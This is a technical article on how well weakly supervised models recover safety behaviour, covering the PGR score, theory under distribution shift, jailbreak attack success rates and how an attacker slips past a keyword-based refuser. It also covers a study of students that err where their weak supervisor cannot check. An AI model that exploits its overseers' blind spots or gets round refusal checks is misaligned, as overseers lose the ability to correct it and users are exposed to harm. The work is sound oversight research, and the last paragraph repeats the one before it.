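# Measuring how much safety behaviour weakly supervised models recover under distribution shift and adaptive attack

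## Weak supervision and the share of the performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to outperform the less capable model whose labels it was trained on. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't reliably judge. Developers make chatbots safe and useful largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. Human reviewers could not reliably say whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, so the model would be trained on ratings that contain mistakes.

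This is difficult to test directly because, on tasks that people cannot judge, nobody can check how well the supervision worked. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a small language model, the weak supervisor, to stand in for the fallible human, and a larger one, the strong student, to stand in for a model more capable than its raters. The experimenters pick a task for which they have the right answers, so they can check the results. The setup needs no human raters and works with any pair of models.

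The student might never do better than its supervisor. Training pushes it to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the errors, and a student that did so perfectly would be exactly as good as its supervisor. The argument that it can do better depends on pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. If a large model has already learned to distinguish code that works from code that doesn't, the weak labels only have to indicate that this is the distinction to apply.

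### The experiment and its score

The procedure has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it further, on one narrow task) with ground-truth labels, the answers that the experimenters treat as correct. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let the supervisor label a fresh set of examples.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels alone. This is the strong student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on ground-truth labels. This is the ceiling model, and it serves only as a yardstick.

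For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other. The labels were soft, meaning they were probabilities such as "80% likely to be true" rather than definite answers. The researchers then tested the supervisor, student and ceiling model on the same questions and scored them against ground truth.

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

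$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{ceiling score} - \text{weak score}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 75%. The student has made up 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so PGR is 15/20, or 75%. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0%, and one that matched the ceiling model would have a PGR of 100%. PGR can also fall outside that range: it would be −25% for a student that got 55% of the test right, and above 100% for one that beat the ceiling model.

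In an image-recognition experiment from the same paper, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. A student built on a stronger model reached 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 41.5%. The more accurate student has the lower score because PGR is relative to what each strong model could have done with perfect labels. PGR also becomes erratic when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling, because it divides by the gap between them.

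### What the original experiment found

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute, on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language datasets, covering areas such as reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and ethics, all recast as yes-or-no questions. On these, students beat their supervisors in almost every case. PGR stayed above 20% even when a very small model supervised a very large one, and was often above 50% for the largest students.

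PGR was less consistent on chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next move. It was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was narrow. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap, the reverse of the pattern on language tasks.

The poorest result came from reward modelling, the task that matters most for safety. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Much of what a chatbot learns about harmful requests can come from this step. On the preference data behind ChatGPT, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size.

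Several changes to the training helped in some settings, but none helped in all of them. The most effective on language tasks was an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence, even when it disagrees with its supervisor. In effect, the student trains towards a blend of the weak label and its own current answer rounded to yes or no, with up to three quarters of the weight on its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, but reported that the method still did not work on ChatGPT preference data. Extra unsupervised training on the text of the preference data, without the preferences, raised the reward models' PGR by roughly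 10 to 20 points.

In side experiments on why a student recovers any of the gap, Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the student could not learn them, averaged them out and ended well above its supervisor. But it did learn the supervisor's errors when they were easy to predict. In the extreme case, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into the question itself, and average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Recovery therefore depends on the pattern of errors in the weak labels as well as their accuracy. This is discouraging for safety, since a supervisor that always overlooks one kind of harm is making the kind of regular error a student can learn.

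The authors also listed reasons why their results might overstate how well the method works. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, and therefore at copying human errors, whereas the large models in the experiment were rather bad at copying the errors of small models. Pretraining text also already contains a great deal of human judgement on the test tasks, which may make good behaviour artificially easy to elicit. They left open how well a student with high PGR would withstand optimization pressure, meaning a process that searches for inputs or outputs on which it goes wrong.

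### Later replications

The basic effect has been reproduced outside OpenAI. The interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, had a model with half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5 0.5B) supervise one with eight billion (Llama 3 8B) on 25 datasets, including the original 22. Every model was already near perfect on four of them, leaving no gap to recover, and PGR was positive on all of the other 21. The remedies did less well. A version of the confidence term improved results on 16 of the 21 datasets, a margin that could easily be chance, though the gain in the original experiment had also come mostly from much larger models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used nearly the same protocol, including the split halves and soft labels, with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B.

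Weakly supervised students usually still fall short of the ceiling model, and *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to believe, lists this gap as one of the standing limitations of weak supervision. Results on preference data vary widely. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public datasets about helpfulness or harmlessness, using supervisors of one to two billion parameters and students of eight billion from the Llama and Qwen families. On test data similar to the training data, plainly trained students beat their supervisors in nine of twelve cases, and in five of those they also beat the ceiling model. PGR ranged from −89% to about 1,000%, but the extremes mean little, since the 1,000% figure reflects a gain of 0.82 percentage points over a supervisor that almost matched the ceiling. These results look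 better than OpenAI's 10%. The narrower range of model sizes cannot fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's reward models also did poorly across narrow gaps, so the datasets presumably explain part of it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues got closer to the original figure. Two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences, again with small Qwen models, and reached a PGR of at most 23%. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, but brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The 97% is valid for that dataset and pair of models, but the agents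 reached it by submitting as many attempts as they liked and seeing the PGR of each. Computing PGR requires the ground truth, so people supervising a model beyond their own understanding would not have this feedback.

### Scores for safety behaviour

Of these experiments, only those using the harmlessness data measure safety. The 22 language datasets include four sets of ethics questions, but no task in which a model must refuse a harmful request. To calculate a PGR for safety behaviour, an experimenter has to choose a safety score and enter each of the three models' values into the formula. Four scores are commonly used.

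*Classification accuracy* is the measure closest to the original experiment. The model labels each request safe or unsafe, and the score is the share it labels correctly.

*Preference accuracy* is the share of test items on which a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Each item is a request with two answers, one of which annotators preferred, for example because it was less harmful. The reward model gives the answers scores $r_1$ and $r_2$. The standard formula converts the difference into a probability that the first answer is better, $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% on average.

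Both of these test judgement, but a model can be good at recognizing a harmful request and still fulfil it, so behaviour needs its own scores. The *safe-response rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model does not fulfil. The *attack success rate* is the share that an attacker gets it to fulfil, for example by rewording the request or adding a string of characters that disrupts the refusal. With one attempt per request and the same judge, the two rates add up to 100%, and PGR is the same for either because its numerator and denominator both change sign. If the attacker may try many times and one success is enough, the attack success rate also depends on the attack budget, which is the queries, compute or working hours available for each request.

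A human or automated judge has to decide what counts as fulfilling a request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) treat refusal and safety as the same thing, a view that other researchers increasingly dispute. By that standard, a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have a perfect safe-response rate.

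The choice of judge also affects the results. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 responses from two Llama models under one attack and scored them with eight automatic evaluators: a search for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. The attack success rate on these fixed outputs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. A human annotator found almost no difference between the two models (4.2% and 5.0%), but one classifier gave the older model more than twice the newer one's rate, and another gave the reverse. Moving the cutoff on a five-point harm scale changed the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Errors of that size would hardly matter if the supervisor and ceiling were 40 points apart, but with a gap of three or four points, the choice of judge could determine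 whether PGR is positive or negative.

### Where a distribution shift can enter

So far the test has mostly resembled the training data. A safety-trained model in use meets requests that nobody thought to include, and to say what changes then one has to keep three bodies of data apart. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, set them out:

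- the data on which the supervisor trained;
- the data that the supervisor labels, on which the student and the ceiling model train;
- the test data.

Jeon and colleagues note that the original experiment assumed that all three came from the same distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it must label or answer, and it can occur at either of two points in this chain.

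When the shift falls at the *labelling joint*, between the supervisor's training data and the data it labels, the supervisor has to label unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues compare it to a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine. In one of their set-ups, a supervisor trained on preferences about helpfulness has to label preferences about harmlessness. The student inherits the supervisor's errors, but the ceiling model does not, because it trains on correct labels for the same data. The test data in this design resemble the labelled data, so the ceiling model's score remains a sound reference for the student's.

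In a shift at the *test joint*, between the labelled data and the test data, the test includes cases the labels did not cover, though the labels themselves may be as good as ever. Le and colleagues create this kind of shift by training on one preference dataset and testing on another. Most of the changes that worry people about deployed models also occur at this joint. Examples include a harm category (a class of harmful request, such as fraud or self-harm) that the training data left out, a request in a language that the safety training did not include, and an attack.

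Like the student, the ceiling model can fail under distribution shift, because correct training labels don't guarantee correct behaviour on other data. In a small demonstration in an appendix to the original paper, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with ground-truth labels and tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as they had without this training, or slightly worse.

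A fixed attack set is a collection of adversarial inputs prepared in advance and not changed for the model under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimizes the inputs against the particular model and defence under test. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly distinguish transfer attacks, which the attacker builds on another model, from direct attacks, which the attacker builds on the target itself. With a fixed set, PGR compares the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model on identical inputs. An adaptive attack gives each model inputs made for it alone, so the three scores in the PGR formula come from three different tests.

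## What theory says about gains on new data

A theory of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why the student doesn't simply learn the supervisor's mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation that relies on the student treating similar inputs alike. Suppose a supervisor wrongly labels one request for a phishing email as safe, but correctly labels twelve paraphrases of it as harmful. A student that gives all thirteen requests the same label matches the supervisor most often by calling them all harmful, which corrects the mistake.

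### How similar inputs correct a wrong label

Let $S$ be the set of all inputs of one class that the supervisor has labelled, such as the harmful requests. Let $y$ be the correct label, $\tilde{y}$ the supervisor's label and $f$ the student's. The supervisor is right on $S^{good}$ and wrong on $S^{bad}$, which makes up a share $\alpha$ of $S$. Each input $x$ has a neighbourhood $N(x)$, for example its fluent paraphrases. The account needs four assumptions.

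- **Accuracy:** the supervisor is right more often than not, so $\alpha < 1/2$.
- **Robustness:** on most inputs, the student gives the same label to the input and to all its neighbours.
- **Expansion:** correctly labelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. For any set $U$ of correctly labelled inputs that the proof needs, if $P(U \mid S^{good}) > q$ then $P(N(U) \mid S^{bad}) > c \cdot P(U \mid S^{good})$. A larger $c$ means that the two parts are more closely connected.
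- **Fit:** the student agrees with most of the weak labels.

With suitable limits on $q$ and on the fit, Lang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err}(f, y) \le \text{err}(f, \tilde{y}) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,P(f \text{ not robust})$$

where err is the share of $S$ on which two labels differ. Say the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the inputs, $c$ is 0.8, and the student disagrees with 15% of the weak labels and is not robust on 2% of inputs. The student's true error is then at most 15 − 4 + 1.3, or about 12%. Without the neighbours, the best available bound would be 15 + 20, or 35%.

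In their experiment, the supervisor was a crude rule for film reviews. It marked a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label otherwise. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence encoder. On negative reviews, the error fell from the supervisor's 11% to 4% in the worst of five training runs, but on positive reviews it rose from 33% to 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the gain came in the class with higher expansion, as the theory predicted. The result also depends on the student's representation, because a student that saw only a list of the words in each review could match every weak label by attending to "incredible" and "horrible", and would then correct none of the supervisor's errors.

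Every probability in this bound refers to inputs that the supervisor labelled. Lang and colleagues have a second theorem for unlabelled inputs, which is the closest this theory comes to covering a harm category left out of the labelled data, but it requires those inputs to have neighbours among the labelled ones. If the labelled inputs are fraud requests, a reworded fraud request may well have such neighbours, but a request about making a toxin has no paraphrase among them, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

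Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, build on this theory and trace the gain to particular training examples. Some inputs contain both an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard one that only the student can use. The supervisor labels these inputs reliably because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them and then handle inputs that contain only the hard pattern. If open and veiled threats never occur in the same training input, the student has few reliable labels for learning to recognise veiled threats.

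Other explanations depend on the student being unable to copy all of its supervisor's errors. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a linear student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 lead to a student error of 3 or 6, depending on which errors the student can represent. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can outperform its supervisor even with the same capacity and training rule, if it gets neither too few weak labels nor too many. With too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. Training for too long can have a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a small neural network corrected labels early in training but could get worse later.

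Some theory is unfavourable even on familiar inputs. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat alignment as a change in how often a model draws on each of several hidden concepts. Under this assumption, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model rewrites the labels first.

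### When the mix of examples changes

These accounts mostly keep the distribution of inputs fixed. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, let it vary in one specific way. In a spurious correlation, a feature tends to occur with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may rely on the background. Photographs with the usual background form the majority group, and exceptions such as a cow in a desert form the minority group. The minority share is $\eta_\ell$ in the supervisor's training data, $\eta_u$ in the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ in the test data, and these shares can differ.

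The theorems concern regression, in which the models predict a number. The correct answer depends only on core features (the animal), in the same way for both groups. Both models could learn the correct rule with enough data, but the supervisor mixes the core features with more of the group features (the background) and so uses its data less efficiently. Liu and colleagues measure excess risk, the average squared error beyond unavoidable noise, in the limit where the number of core features and the number of examples grow in proportion. The supervisor's excess risk is

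$$\sigma_y^2 \gamma \left( p_T + \frac{\lVert(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)\,\mu_T\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} \right)$$

and the student's is

$$\sigma_y^2 \gamma \left( p_{T \wedge S} + \frac{\lVert(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t - \eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\rVert^2}{\sigma_\xi^2} \right)$$

plus a term that becomes negligible when the supervisor labels many examples. Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the noise in the correct labels, $\gamma$ is the ratio of core features to the supervisor's training examples, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the spread of the group features. The vectors $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ give the difference between the groups as the supervisor and the student represent it. The matrix $\Xi$ measures how similar those representations are. The number $p_T$ grows with the group features that the supervisor uses, and $p_{T \wedge S}$, which is never larger, with those that the two models share.

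The formulas are much simpler if the models share no group features, so that $\Xi = 0$ and $p_{T \wedge S} = 1$. Write $D$ for $\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2/\sigma_\xi^2$, the separation between the groups. The student's gain, meaning the supervisor's risk minus the student's, is then

$$\sigma_y^2 \gamma \left[ (p_T - 1) + D\left((\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2\right) \right]$$

If the unlabelled data have the same minority share as the supervisor's data, the last term is zero and the student always does better than the supervisor. If the shares differ, the student can do worse, however many examples the supervisor labels. This happens because the supervisor makes random errors in how it uses the background. These errors tend to average out on the supervisor's own mix of groups, but on a different mix they leave a consistent bias, which the student learns as if it were part of the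 correct rule.

PGR can be derived from the theorems, though they don't state it. A ceiling model trained on unlimited correct labels has no excess risk in this setting, so PGR is one minus the ratio of the student's excess risk to the supervisor's. The table uses $p_T = 3$ and $D = 30$, and gives risks in units of $\sigma_y^2\gamma$.

| Minority share in supervisor's data | In unlabelled data | In test data | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk | PGR |
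|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 70% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 3.3 | 3.7 | −12% |
| 40% | 40% | 100% | 13.8 | 1.0 | 93% |
| 40% | 10% | 100% | 13.8 | 3.7 | 73% |

When the supervisor labels data unlike the data it was trained on, PGR falls from 70% to below zero. Jeon and colleagues found something similar in practice. When the supervisor had to label corrupted images, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. Testing only on the minority group instead raises PGR to 93%, because the supervisor does much worse on that group, while the student does no better than before. A student that shares some of the supervisor's group features would usually do worse too. The ceiling model stays perfect throughout only because the setting assumes that it can learn the correct rule.

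Liu and colleagues also tested the predictions on four image datasets, training only the final layer of pretrained vision models. When they trained the supervisor on balanced data, students gained more as the unlabelled data became more balanced. But when the supervisor's data contained few or no minority examples, balancing the unlabelled data reduced the gain. Collecting more rare cases for the student therefore doesn't necessarily help if the supervisor can't label them.

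Their remedy is to follow the usual weak-to-strong training with a second round, in which they retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for only the examples on which the student is most confident. They also use a loss function that penalizes the student less for confidently contradicting a label. The method needs no information about which group an example belongs to. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance, with mean relative improvements from 4.3% to 11.7% across the datasets. For the worst-performing group, the improvement was 21% on a bird dataset and 4% and 8% on two other datasets.

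Part of the benefit comes from discarding minority examples. When the supervisor's data are skewed and the unlabelled data are balanced, fewer of the confident examples come from the minority, so its share of the student's training data is closer to its share of the supervisor's. On the bird images, retraining on all the examples rather than only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while returning to the standard loss lowered it by only 2.4. This remedy is somewhat awkward for safety training, because the discarded examples might be the unusual harmful requests that the student most needs to see. Liu and colleagues tested it only on images.

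### A student that learns keywords

A toy example shows how a good score on ordinary data can hide a complete failure elsewhere. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests like those in the training data, and 900 of them contain a word from some list, such as "bomb" or "counterfeit". The supervisor notices a listed word two times out of three and refuses those 600 requests. It misses the other 300 at random, and also misses all 100 requests without a listed word. The student averages out the random misses and learns the rule "refuse when a listed keyword appears", so it refuses 900. The ceiling model, trained on correct labels, refuses 950. With safe-response rates as the scores,

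$$\text{PGR} = \frac{90 - 60}{95 - 60} = \frac{30}{35} \approx 86\%$$

Now test the models on a left-out harm category, such as manipulating a lonely person into handing over their savings, in which no request contains a listed word. The supervisor and the student refuse nothing. If the ceiling model refuses 80%,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0 - 0}{80 - 0} = 0\%$$

If the supervisor had refused 10% of these requests because of some other cue that the student never picked up, PGR would be −14%.

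This student behaves as the label-correction account predicts. It corrects the 300 random misses because their neighbours are correctly labelled. The theorem doesn't cover the 100 requests without keywords, because it requires the supervisor to be right on more than half of the group, and the supervisor gets all of them wrong. The ceiling model does better only because its training data included harmful requests without keywords. If every harmful request in training had contained a keyword, the keyword rule would have fitted the correct labels perfectly, and the ceiling model might have learned that rule too, in which case PGR would be 0/0.

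*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that when a two-layer network learns a simple logical rule, a shortcut feature eventually suppresses the real one if the shortcut's correlation with the label is as strong as possible. By analogy, even a capable student might learn a list of words instead of the real concept of harm. Large pretrained models may behave differently, since they start with far richer features.

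*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a condition under which success in training carries over to new data. Suppose the correct rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features. If those features have the same distribution in the test data as in training, a rule that fits enough training examples will also do well on the test, even if everything else about the inputs changes. The keyword student fails this condition because the listed words occur in 90% of harmful requests on the ordinary test and in none from the new category. When the condition fails, the gain can be negative. If the correct answer is $x_1$ and a second feature $x_2$ is always 0 in training, the rule "$x_1$, but reversed when $x_2$ is 1" fits the training data perfectly and is always wrong on a test where $x_2$ is always 1.

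### Why an attacker falls outside these results

All these theorems bound an average over some distribution of inputs. An attacker needs only one input that works, and such inputs can be easy to find even when the student's average error is very low. Suppose a student refuses 99.9% of the paraphrases of every harmful request. An attacker who tries 1,000 paraphrases at random has a $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who searches intelligently would need fewer attempts.

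Lang and colleagues explicitly allow for adversarial examples. The more general version of their theorem requires only that the student give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, so the bound can hold even if every input has an adversarial example nearby. The stricter version assumes, rather than proves, that most inputs have no such examples within the chosen neighbourhood, so a neighbourhood of fluent paraphrases would not cover an attack that appends a string of gibberish.

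The other results have similar gaps. Liu and colleagues let the minority share of the test data reach 100%, but the test inputs are still random draws from the minority group. Aaronson and colleagues require the features that the student relies on to keep their distribution, but an attacker would change exactly those features. For example, an attacker could get past the keyword student just by avoiding the listed words.

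None of this proves that weakly supervised students are easier to attack than their ceiling models, which also have no guarantee against inputs an attacker chooses.

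## Safety experiments tested on data like the training data

In theory, a gain is guaranteed only on inputs that resemble the labelled ones, so a weakly supervised student should do best on a matched test, whose items come from the same source as its training data. Results from such tests on safety data vary widely. One student recovered less than a fifth of the performance gap, while several others outperformed the ceiling model.

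### Recognizing unsafe prompts

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, had GPT-2 small supervise GPT-2 medium, two early OpenAI language models. The task was to label a prompt as safe or unsafe, and the score was classification accuracy. The 6,421 unsafe prompts came from AdvBench and S-Eval, two public collections of harmful requests. These contained too few safe prompts, so ChatGPT wrote most of the 5,047 that the experiment used. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so

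$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.750 - 0.725}{0.863 - 0.725} = \frac{0.025}{0.138} \approx 0.181$$

This is closer to Burns and colleagues' results for reward models, where students rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap, than to their results on ordinary language tasks.

The models may not have learned to recognize danger. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts when asked for "safe and useful prompts", and the published examples read like essay questions on subjects such as music festivals, the World Bank and hydrogen fuel cells. They differ from a request for malware in topic and style as well as in safety. None of them is a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that only recognized ChatGPT's essay questions could do well on this test.

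Ye and colleagues then tried to improve the labels. They trained several supervisors on random resamples of the training data and combined their answers by voting. The supervisor's score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, while the ceiling stayed at 0.863. But PGR fell:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.754 - 0.731}{0.863 - 0.731} = \frac{0.023}{0.132} \approx 0.174$$

The student's score rose by 0.004, while its supervisor's rose by 0.006. If the supervisor's score rises by $\delta$ and the ceiling doesn't change, the student's score has to rise by $(1 - \text{PGR})\,\delta$ to keep PGR constant. Here that would have been 0.819 × 0.006, or about 0.005, slightly more than the student gained. Li and Cai's theory suggests a possible explanation. A student already filters out some of its supervisor's errors, so if voting removes mainly those errors, the labels become more accurate without improving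 the student much.

A difference this small may also be due to chance. On a test of 2,000 prompts, an improvement of 0.004 would be eight prompts, and Ye and colleagues report neither the size of their test set nor results from repeated runs. The voting made almost no practical difference to the student.

### From recognition to behaviour

A second experiment in the same paper looked at what models write. GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued a sentence, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier, rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The paper prints a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives

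$$\text{PGR} = \frac{0.222 - 0.259}{0.200 - 0.259} = \frac{0.037}{0.059} \approx 0.63$$

The printed figure is probably a slip, since it gives the share of the gap that the student did *not* recover, 0.022/0.059. The corrected result is much better than the one for unsafe prompts. It's doubtful how much of it is good behaviour, though, because nonsense is often inoffensive, and one of the student's continuations includes the words "i am a black knight in the face of the world".

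The examples from the safety task have the same problem. When asked how to build a website that automatically plays adult videos, the ceiling model refused, the supervisor wrote a sentence about being grateful for one's parents, and the student wrote one about not needing to thank anyone. Ye and colleagues treat the last two replies as failures to identify an unsafe prompt, but neither fulfils the request, so a safe-response rate would count both as successes.

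The opposite mismatch matters more for a capable model, which may correctly classify a prompt as unsafe and still carry it out. Safety training has also moved away from sorting prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o3, which was trained to refuse unsafe requests, with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained to keep its answers safe. A model trained like GPT-5 Thinking may properly give a partial answer to a prompt that a classifier would label unsafe. Its accuracy at labelling prompts is weak evidence of whether it left out the right parts.

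### Choosing the less harmful answer

Le and colleagues' harmlessness experiments used much newer models and came out very differently. These are reward models, scored by preference accuracy. On matched test data, averaged over three runs, Le and colleagues obtained these results for plainly trained students:

| Dataset | Model family | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
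| Anthropic Harmless | Llama | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 123% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Qwen | 71.80% | 73.28% | 72.72% | 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.92% | 90.83% | 89.28% | 146% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | Llama | 89.21% | 90.24% | 91.06% | 56% |
| RAIL | Qwen | 89.31% | 88.80% | 91.98% | −19% |

In four of the six cases the student beat the ceiling model, but the students' gains were not much bigger than in the GPT-2 experiment. The Llama student's gain of 3.1 percentage points on Anthropic Harmless produced a PGR of 123% because the ceiling model was only 2.5 points above the supervisor. In the GPT-2 experiment that gap was 13.8 points, so a gain of 2.5 points produced a PGR of only 18%.

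The gaps are probably narrow in part because of the starting models. Meta had already tuned both Llama models to follow instructions, so they had presumably learned a good deal about harmful answers before the experiment and had less to learn from correct labels. Noise in the human preferences may also have hurt the ceiling models. A supervisor's soft labels can smooth out some of that noise, which would help explain how a student could outperform a model trained on the original labels. Some of the wins may be luck, since the gaps range from 0.08 to 3.36 points and the standard deviations between runs are as high as 0.77 points.

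### Errors under conflicting goals

Developers usually train a model to be helpful as well as harmless, and these goals conflict when the most helpful answer to a request is harmful. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, examined which test items a student gets wrong when its training includes this conflict.

They took 12,000 answer pairs from CAI-Harmless, a harmlessness dataset, and split them equally. The supervisor and ceiling model trained on one third, the supervisor labelled another third for the student, and the rest served as the test. The reward models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models from Meta, with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, paired so that a weaker model always supervised a stronger one. The researchers trained each student in three ways:

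- With *no conflict*, it learned only from the supervisor's harmlessness labels.
- With an *explicit conflict*, an extra term in the training objective pushed the student further towards the harmful answer whenever it already preferred that answer.
- With an *implicit conflict*, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs about helpfulness.

Let $M(x)$ be the probability a model assigns to the correct preference on test item $x$. Yang and colleagues say that a model "knows" an item if $M(x)$ is at least 0.75. Call $B$ the set of items that the ceiling model knows and the supervisor doesn't:

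$$B = \{x : M_{\text{ceiling}}(x) \ge 0.75 > M_{\text{weak}}(x)\}$$

Their deception score looks at the items that the student gets right without the conflict and wrong with it, and gives the share that lie in $B$:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{\left|\{x \in B : M_{\text{no conflict}}(x) \ge 0.5 > M_{\text{conflict}}(x)\}\right|}{\left|\{x : M_{\text{no conflict}}(x) \ge 0.5 > M_{\text{conflict}}(x)\}\right|}$$

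So the score measures how concentrated the damage from the conflict is in cases where the ceiling model is confidently right and the supervisor is not. The student may have been quite unsure about these cases even without the conflict. In the paper's main example, a request for ways to steal electricity, the ceiling model gave the correct preference a probability of 0.99 and the supervisor gave it 0.43. The student gave it 0.53 without the conflict and 0.30 with it.

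On reward modelling, every score was around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 was the supervisor. Scores rose with stronger students and fell with stronger supervisors. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they set the confidence threshold between 0.70 and 0.85, and when they trained language models directly on preferences, with students as large as Llama-3-70B. They ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but the trend is fairly credible because it was consistent across many model pairs.

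Direct training on preferences also weakened the weak-to-strong effect. Students beat their supervisors in most of the reward-modelling experiments. But with SimPO, which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model, students of the two smallest supervisors did worse than their supervisors, and better supervisors didn't reliably fix this.

### Is it deception?

The experiment involves no deception in the ordinary sense of making someone believe something false, usually on purpose. The supervisor labels the data once and never inspects the student's answers, and the training objective does not reward hiding mistakes.

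Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the student can infer from the labels where its supervisor's knowledge ends, and gives up accuracy there first. A simpler explanation is ordinary imitation. The supervisor's labels for items like those in $B$ are uncertain or wrong, so a student trained on them ends up near 50% on such items. Slight pressure from a conflicting goal then changes those answers first, whether or not the student represents the limits of its supervisor's knowledge.

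The supervisor's labels for items like those in $B$ are uncertain or wrong, so a student trained on them ends up assigning probabilities near 50% on such items. Slight pressure from a conflicting goal then flips those answers first, whether or not the student has any representation of its supervisor's limits.

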